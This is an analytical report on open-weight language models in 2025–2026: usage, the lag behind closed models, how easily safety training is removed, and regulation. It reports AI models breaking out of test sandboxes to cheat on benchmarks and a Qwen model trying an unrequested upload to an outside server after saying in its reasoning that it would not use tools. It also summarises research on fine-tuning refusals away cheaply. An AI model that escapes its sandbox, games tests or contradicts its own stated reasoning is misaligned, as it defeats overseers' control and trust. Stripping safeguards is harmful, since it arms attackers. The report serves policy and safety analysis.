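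Total downloads of Llama models, however, rose from 323.7 million by September 2025 to 476 million by March 2026, so almost a third of them came in half a year when Llama had no new models. Some of those downloads were automatic, because test systems often fetch the same small model repeatedly. But a company that downloaded Llama once and has used it every day since counts only once.

OpenRouter users can switch models easily, but someone who has fine-tuned Llama has to repeat the work on a new base model. That probably explains much of the difference and suggests that derivatives keep an old model in use for quite a while. But Lambert and Brand counted only new derivatives, so their figures don't measure how long people keep using the ones they already have.

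*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measured how long researchers keep using language models. Trišović collected 108,514 papers that cited any of 62 models and used another model to identify the roughly 22,500 that had worked with one rather than merely mentioned it. The paper defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release, so a model released in 2023 would last less than half as long as one from 2020. Models from 2019 took four years to reach peak use, and those from 2022 took two.

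Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are, but the result held when the analysis included only models with a longer record. Open weights made little difference to a model's lifespan. They did matter for repeating old experiments, because researchers can run archived weights indefinitely but can't use a closed model once its developer retires it.

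### How far open models trail closed ones

An open model's age matters less if closed models are not much better. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available on its index and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open models were four months behind on average, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

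"Not significantly better" is a generous test because an open model can pass it with a lower score. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had 153.5, but the scores are uncertain enough that K2.6 might have been as good. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

Even that lag may be an underestimate, because developers of open models may tune them harder for public tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret.

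The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other computer-security skills, where GLM-5.3 is the best open model. The lag is about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for computer security, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

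### If open releases stopped

If every developer stopped publishing weights while closed models kept improving, an open model that started g months behind them would be g + t months behind after t months.

| Measure | Lag when releases stop | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 4 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| Epoch AI's index, stricter test | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
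| Computer security, Epoch AI | 6–7 months | 18–19 months | 30–31 months |
| Secret benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months | 20–22 months | 32–34 months |

Mozilla converted the lag between open and closed models from months into task length. It used data from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete half of the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months and open models were 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. After a year without open releases, that ratio would be about 7.9. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, could handle tasks of about 12 hours. If an open model had stopped at about seven hours, a closed one would have reached about 54 hours a year later.

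A complete halt is unlikely because many companies would have to stop at once. If Moonshot had never released K2.6, the best open model that April would have been Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which was 13 days older and scored 1.7 points lower, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. However, the Chinese government could stop several of the leading developers together, and the remaining open models would then come mostly from companies such as Meta and OpenAI that keep their best models closed.

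A halt in open releases might also be hard to recognise at first. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more. Users could wait months for a model's weights before realising they weren't coming.

Developers would more probably close their best models and keep publishing small ones, as Alibaba has mostly done. The lag would then level off. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. If that pattern continued, people who relied on small open models would stay about a year behind.

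For many uses, a lag of 16 months would matter little. A hospital that summarises records with an open model could keep doing so, and the cost would fall as computing got cheaper. On OpenRouter, the best translation models didn't lose their share of revenue as they aged. RedMonk argues that the important threshold is the level closed models reached in November 2025, when they became far more useful, and that open models have since reached it too. If releases stopped now, users would still have models at that level.

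The lag would hurt people who compete with users of newer models. In a comparison of professional work that Mozilla cites, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test that required finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm that depended on an open model for such work would fall further behind each month and would probably start paying for a closed one.

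Computer security is the most worrying case, because attackers don't have to use the same models as defenders. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders often need open models, since closed ones may refuse to handle attack code. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face was attacked in 2026, the closed models it tried refused to help, so it used a GLM model. If its defenders had used a model 16 months behind, they could have missed weaknesses that attackers with a newer model would have found.

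## Do the safety measures in released weights last?

Usually, the developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, separate programs check what users send and what the model writes back, and staff can close the account of anyone who misuses it. The training is the only one of these protections that comes with downloaded weights, and people who download them can try to remove it.

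### What comes with a download

Most developers train a finished model to refuse certain requests. Some also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers have also tried to make models tamper-resistant by training them so that their other safeguards are hard to undo. The effects of all three measures are in the weights that people download, while filters, account bans and monitoring run on the host's machines.

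| Safeguard | Where it is | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | They still work, but the user can train them away |
| Knowledge left out of training | In the weights | It is still missing, but the user can supply it |
| Tamper resistance | In the weights | It slows down attempts to remove the other safeguards |
| Filters on prompts and answers | On the host's machines | The user has none, unless they install some |
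| Account bans and monitoring | On the host's machines | Nobody watches the user or can cut them off |
| Updates | On the host's machines | Users get one only if they download a new version |

A commercial host can put filters around an open-weight model, but the host chooses them, and a customer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. The developer usually has little influence over either choice. Even Zhipu's security review for GLM-5.3 applies only to the largest hosts.

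The difference in safety between hosted and downloaded copies also grows over time. If someone finds a wording that gets past the model's refusals, the host can block it for every customer once it has a fix, but downloaded copies keep the weakness.

### How easily refusals came off in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University used OpenAI's paid customer service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents, and afterwards the model would answer almost any harmful request. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though not as much. That year Simon Lermen and colleagues also reported undoing the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 for under $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. OpenAI could start screening the data its customers submitted, but Meta had no similar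 control over Llama 2.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that helps to explain why safety measures are so easy to remove. Further training mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons still contains that information, so an attacker only has to change how it responds.

So many people adapt open models that some may have unintentionally weakened the refusals by training on harmless data.

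Researchers then tried to make the safeguards harder to remove. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published one of the best-known methods, which was meant to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile training. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights after a batch of examples. Other groups found that the method did not reliably withstand this training and that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within a few hundred steps.

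### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all of the text and removed text related to biological threats for the others. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a long list, or about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

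The researchers measured the result with biology questions that experts consider related to threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer on the original four-choice test scores 46%, while random guessing should score about 25%. So they left out every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and they also ran a version that didn't show the choices together.

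The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, and about as well on everything else. The researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and their scores stayed low. Earlier methods had failed after at most a few hundred steps. Training on harmless text also made no difference to the filtered models. However, training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

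This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive in released weights, but 10,000 steps of hostile training is not a lot. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour each, and an attacker who can afford that can probably afford ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. The threat-related texts they used come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

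The filtered models failed in other ways:

- They could use dangerous information that someone gave them. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood hostile training and supplied passages together.
- Filtering does not seem to work for behaviour such as writing abuse. Models from another project that had trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt than ordinary ones.
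- Training on deliberately false biology, which was supposed to strengthen the protection, sometimes raised the models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. Rudeness, for example, doesn't depend on any rare fact. If they are right, filtering should work better against biological weapons than against hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is also ordinary programming knowledge.

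The models in this experiment were small and weaker than other open models of the same size, and they had not been trained as chatbots. The experiment therefore doesn't show that filtering would hold up in a model like Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger version could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training system, and did not publish the models they made.

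Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions. The risk of testing only the released version was clearest on long written questions about biological threats, where that version scored zero because it refused to answer and the altered one scored higher than human experts. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could turn it into.

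The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of four biology tests and lost on the other three. It was also weaker than o3 at computer security. In separate biology tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. A group of OpenAI staff reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" risk level in biology, chemistry or computer security, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

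OpenAI deserves credit for attacking its own model, and few developers have published anything similar. But it also judged the results, and it wanted to release the model. Its argument relied partly on comparing gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, which Wallace and colleagues had not trained in the same hostile way. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, so the error doesn't favour OpenAI. A bigger weakness is that the test was limited to the methods, data and search tools OpenAI had in 2025. Anyone attacking gpt-oss today can use better ones, and OpenAI can no longer change the released model in response.

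The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, even though OpenAI had cut several sets of biology-related training data roughly in half for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the most likely explanation is that halving the data is much weaker than removing it. If a fact appears in a thousand documents and five hundred are removed, a model will probably still learn it from the rest.

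### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a great deal more training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the last stage of training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

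Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and gave each model three attempts to produce a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the company's scores for K3 and a rival open model.

| Model | Share of tasks solved | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
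|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it had gained since K3. All four percentages correspond exactly to whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the model's score fell by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

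The result is what one would expect from *Deep Ignorance*. A model that is very good at programming can work out a lot about attacks without having seen many of them. The result also makes the removal look more like a small reduction in ability than a safeguard. An attacker could get a slightly better score by downloading DeepSeek's model instead.

Moonshot aimed to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" and didn't claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. It told users that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier calls this argument serious but points out that outsiders couldn't check the comparison with closed models, because Moonshot used its own test.

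On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported an outside test of the model on new cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack. K3.1 Pro did about as well on three of them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, and neither completed the hardest one. No other open-weight model had reached that level. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had placed K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

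AISI's result supports Moonshot's claim to be behind the frontier, since Anthropic had stronger models than Mythos 5 by then. But being behind offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic can monitor how people use Mythos 5 and cut them off, while nobody can do that for a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro. AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as advance notice of when an ability will be available without such protections. AISI recorded no refusals from K3.1 Pro, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove any for work like AISI's tasks.

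Somebody with enough money could also add the missing training. K3.1 Pro is too large for most people to train further, but Harvey adapted K3 for legal work, so at least some start-ups can do it.

### A fault that Cohere reported two months after release

Safeguards can also be missing because nobody knew about a problem. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of its next model design, on 24 August 2026. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

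Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The model was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, it instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short test string to a storage area on Alibaba Cloud. Just beforehand, it had written in its reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

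The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same task again the model wrote a correct rule. But Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such calls. Its researchers also had the model complete the start of its own command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these attempts, the model chose an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys.

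Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or deliberate. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) collects the objections of other specialists, and they are fairly strong:

- Cohere sells its own models to governments, and its report asks governments to set rules about where models come from.
- It published a record of only one attempt, which ends before the result of the upload.
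- Its follow-up experiment started the model off in the middle of a network command, which may have pushed it towards writing an address. The addresses it wrote also included Amazon and Microsoft servers.
- Nobody ran Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek's models through the same test. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers, so Qwen isn't the only open model that has behaved badly.
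- The news site VentureBeat looked for the storage area in Beijing and found nothing there, though it may have existed during the test.

The behaviour is more likely a leftover from training. If Alibaba trained the model on its own cloud and had it practise saving files there, the model might occasionally do the same elsewhere. There is no evidence that anyone built the behaviour in on purpose, but Alibaba had not replied to questions from two news sites when KIberblick published its account.

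Whatever the cause, the case weakens one of the main arguments for open weights. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the common belief that a company's data can't leave its systems if it runs the model on its own servers. An agent that can run commands on a machine with an internet connection may be able to send data out, though a model that only answers questions can't.

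### What a developer can do about existing copies

If Alibaba found the cause and trained a corrected version, it could immediately switch its own API to the new model. It could also replace the files on Hugging Face, so programs that download the model every time they run would get the corrected weights. It could post a warning on the model's page and ask commercial hosts to switch.

None of this would change a copy that someone had already saved, because a file of weights doesn't check for updates as many programs do. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had more than three million downloads by late October, though many were probably automatic repeats, and Alibaba has no list of who has a copy. Other people had made compressed versions and coding models from it. Each would keep the fault until its maker rebuilt it from the corrected weights, and some makers will have moved on to other projects.

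Alibaba would also have trouble proving that it had fixed the fault. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 calls, a tester who makes 100,000 calls has a 37% chance of never seeing it. So more faults like this one will probably turn up only after release, when millions of people are using the weights.

The people who run the model therefore have to protect themselves. KIberblick recommends blocking any outgoing connections that an agent's task doesn't require, keeping real passwords out of test environments, and recording every command the model tries to run, including blocked ones. Cohere noticed the upload only because it had kept such records. The model's written reasoning would not have helped, and Cohere concluded that "A reasoning trace is not a security boundary." These measures would work just as well against a deliberate backdoor as against a bad habit, so users don't need to know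 Alibaba's intentions to protect themselves. Someone who only chats with the model on a laptop, without giving it any tools, faces little risk from this fault.

### Models with the safeguards removed

Most people don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves, because others have done it and published the result. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions. In a 2025 paper in *Future Internet*, Bahrad Sokhansanj counted 8,608 public repositories of models modified to weaken their safeguards. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

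The count is rough because more than half of the repositories held versions packaged for ordinary computers, and many of these are probably copies of the same altered model in different formats. It also leaves out models that people modified and kept private, as a careful criminal would. The 8,608 repositories are a tiny share of all the models on Hugging Face, but one good uncensored version of each popular model is enough to supply everyone who wants it.

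A website can delete altered models, as Civitai did with models that imitate real people, but users have usually been able to find copies elsewhere. Trained refusals are still useful because most people never look for an altered version, and a refusal stops a teenager or an impulsive person from getting an answer in a few seconds. Refusals do little to stop someone willing to spend an evening looking for an altered version.

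### When the last open model stays the last

A developer that keeps publishing open models can put better safeguards into each one, and some users will switch to the newer model. If the developer stops, its last open model keeps the safeguards it had at release. People kept downloading Llama models long after Meta stopped releasing new ones, and those models had been trained to refuse requests in 2025 or earlier, without anything Meta had learned about safety since.

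Users of open models can miss out on safety work when a company keeps its newest flagship closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Stan reported that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anyone who wants an open Qwen flagship still has to use Qwen3.8-Max. Removing the attack data would also have done more good in an open model, since Alibaba can monitor and filter use of a closed one. The smaller Qwen4 models may get the same treatment, in which case users of open models would benefit from some of this work.

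Outsiders can make an abandoned model somewhat safer. A host can run newer filters on its inputs and outputs, and anyone with the weights can train it to refuse more requests. They can't easily remove dangerous knowledge, because training a finished model to remove it usually hides the knowledge instead of erasing it. Removing it properly would require filtering the original training data, which the developer has seldom published, and training the model again from scratch.

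Attackers, meanwhile, can keep working on the same unchanged model. They can share methods that work and connect an old model to newer search tools that supply information its developer left out of training. The danger doesn't necessarily grow, because software companies fix the flaws that an old model knows how to exploit, and most attackers would prefer a newer model if they could get one. But if every developer stopped releasing open models at about the same time, attackers without access to closed models would have nothing newer to switch to. They would keep using the last open models, as would hospitals, small companies and others that depended on them.

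## Does the need for revenue make open releases safer or riskier?

The need for revenue could make open releases safer by giving developers reasons to keep more control, since they can't update or switch off copies of a model that people have downloaded. A company that needs revenue has reasons to keep its best model on its own machines, sell access for a while before publishing weights, and make large hosts sign contracts. But it also has a reason to release early and test little, because it has to win customers before its rivals do, and it may spend most of its safety effort on the models that earn money. In 2025 and 2026, developers that charged more gained more control, but there is much less evidence that they used it to make their models safer.

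### Switching a model off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

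The withdrawal shows that a closed model can be withdrawn almost at once, but it is weak evidence that closing models makes people safer. The government forced the decision, the models were back within three weeks, and American customers whom the order didn't cover lost access too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order's legal basis, the department's claim that access to a model counts as an export, "novel". *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic hadn't signed July's open-weights letter, though it had made much the same case when it lost its own models.

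Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them. That is true, but closed models can also do damage before anyone switches them off. According to Axios, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's live systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

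CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how Zhipu's model behaves when someone downloads it and runs it without the filters that a developer can use on its own machines. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks, with up to 300 messages each. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

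CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, so the comparison doesn't show how well Zhipu protects its own paid service. The test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI comes closer to showing how well a developer protects its paid service, because they published it while Moonshot was still the only company selling access to the model. Moonshot could have filtered harmful requests on its own machines, but the safeguards in place didn't stop K3 from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network.

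### Time to test before the weights come out

The eleven days when Moonshot was the only seller of K3 also gave outsiders time to test the model. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on day seven. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts.

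If the testers had found something more alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. But it had already promised a release date, and the way it hosted the model let the testers run only some of their evaluations. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. CAISI could download GLM-5.2, so it ran nine tests of ability and several more of security and safeguards. But CAISI's parent agency, the standards body NIST, published that report a month after the weights came out (NIST, 2026).

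| Model, 2026 | Launch | Weights public | Government test published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | 17 July, 31 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 23 July, four days before the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About two weeks later | After the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | By 5 November | 8 December, about a month after the weights |

Only one of the four tests came out in time to affect the release. The agencies may have shared results privately earlier, but extra time before a release doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for testing.

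Zhipu delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks, specifically for safety. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and spent the delay on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. In September an American developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes that finding in a joint report with the House's committee on China, and adds that anyone could strip the safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing.

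Revenue from closed models may make it easier for a developer to delay an open release. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more tests, and the delay cost it little because it earned its money from other models. A delay would be much more expensive for a start-up whose sales depend on its next open release.

### What developers publish about safety

When Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, it claimed that the model's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI, Zhipu published no test results for hacking ability, resistance to attacks on agents, or safeguards. This is what one would expect if competition for customers rewards benchmark scores but not safety testing. However, none of 31 publicly known methods for hijacking an AI agent worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI thought it was probably more robust to such attacks than other open-weight models. In 2025,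 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed security among the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models.

Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January to $65 billion in July, but it published no safety results for GLM-5.2 despite being a listed company. In August it published hacking scores for GLM-5.3. Moonshot, which is private, went further by comparing K3.1 Pro with a version that had kept its hacking data. The public argument over the hacking skills of open models explains both disclosures better than stock-market rules do.

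The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, published the broadest comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The last column below gives the status of each company's best models at that time.

| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Best models |
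|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Closed |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Closed |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Closed |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | Open |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Closed |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Open |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Some open, some closed |

The top four companies all kept their best models closed, but they are also among the richest and have published safety frameworks for years. xAI also keeps its best models closed, and it got an F. Zhipu and Alibaba are a fairer comparison because both are Chinese and neither has published a safety framework. Zhipu published its best model and Alibaba didn't, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Zhipu may have gained a little by answering the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety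 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The index grades companies rather than individual models, so it can't show whether a developer takes more care with its open models or its closed ones. One of its indicators is whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is nearly impossible for a developer that publishes weights.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Competition therefore seems to weaken safety promises whether or not a company publishes weights.

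### Which models get the safety work

A few developers have disclosed enough to compare the safety precautions they take with open and closed models. Alibaba removed data on attack skills from the training of Qwen4-Max, which it kept closed, and hasn't promised the same for its open models. The other three developers took extra precautions with their open models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open safety training that the closed version didn't get. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro because it was going to publish the weights, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss against hostile training before releasing it.

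These developers had good reason to take extra care over the safety of the open model, since they couldn't correct it after release. But developers rarely announce that they skipped safety work, so the examples probably overstate how common such care is. Moonshot said much less about K3, and NVIDIA's page for the model lists both its training data and its testing data as "undisclosed".

A company could also use safety as an excuse for closing a model it wants to sell. Among the developers that closed models, only OpenAI and Meta mentioned safety, so the others don't seem to have needed that excuse.

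One way to judge whether a company's safety concerns are sincere is to look at what it does when caution costs money. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their strongest models for finding security holes. Those decisions lost them customers, so the concern is probably real, but it also suits their business. Both companies were lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter in favour of open weights, according to a New York Times report described in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after GLM-5.3 came out, the warning could have been both sincere and convenient. Tests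 by government agencies are better evidence than such warnings, though American agencies also have an interest in how Chinese models compare.

### How charging changes a developer's duties in the EU

The rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer is exempt from some of them if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence. To qualify, it also can't monetise the model and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, according to the European Commission guidelines described in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators use them when they enforce the Act.

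| Duty | Open-source and not monetised | Monetised | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
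| Notifying the Commission, testing for and reducing serious risks, reporting incidents, securing the model | No | No | Yes |

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for models that could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties for such models apply to open-source models too.

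Moonshot's K3 licence probably fails the conditions for the exemption in two ways, because it restricts who may host the model and is designed to make money from hosts. But this hardly matters, because K3 is so large that it has almost certainly passed the threshold for systemic risk, and Moonshot would have the same duties if it dropped the fee. Losing the exemption matters only for smaller models, and the duties that come back are mostly paperwork. They could help a regulator or a company that builds on the model, but they don't require the developer to test whether the model is dangerous.

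Someone who modifies a model can also count as its provider, with the same duties, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Hardly anyone who removes a model's refusals will come near that threshold. If a model cost $30 million in computing to train, a third would be $10 million, while removing the refusals costs a few thousand dollars.

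Qiu and colleagues include such an exemption in their theory of when developers open their models. A regulator chooses a level of openness, and a developer that stays below it pays a cost. They find that the effect of changing the level or the cost depends on how capable the model is. In the invented example, charging hosts a 20% royalty brought the developer $73 million a year more than a permissive licence did. Documentation and a representative in Europe would cost much less than that, so the exemption wouldn't stop such a company from charging.

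### Regulating American hosts through their contracts

American law may give the government more power over a model once its developer charges for it. Peter Harrell, an export controls expert and former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government ban free downloads of weights. A download could count as an exempt transfer of "information", and the government's usual powers over trade with foreign companies wouldn't then apply.

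Interconnected points out that once a host signs an agreement with Moonshot, it is hard to argue that no transaction is taking place. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, though it has rarely used that power. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host with a contract would clearly be doing business with it.

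In principle the government could make open models safer by, for example, allowing hosting agreements only if the hosts filter requests for help with cyberattacks. The agreements are private, so outsiders don't know whether any contain safety terms. Such a rule would also not cover hosts below K3's $20 million threshold or anyone who runs the model for their own use.

Such a rule would also favour developers that charge nothing. DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, so American hosts can sell them without signing a contract that the government could block. If the government blocked agreements with Moonshot, the company could avoid the rule by dropping its fee and returning to a permissive licence. The government would then have less control over K3's successors than it has over K3.

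Putting a company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, does not by itself keep its models out of the American market. Zhipu is on the list, yet its GLM models were the most used open-weight models on Databricks' platform in early November.

### The American debate over Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered restricting Chinese open models since at least 2025. It looked at sanctions, security warnings and an order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models guarantee the models' security and pay for any breaches. The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules that summer, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. An interagency panel also approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration hasn't added them, according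 to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

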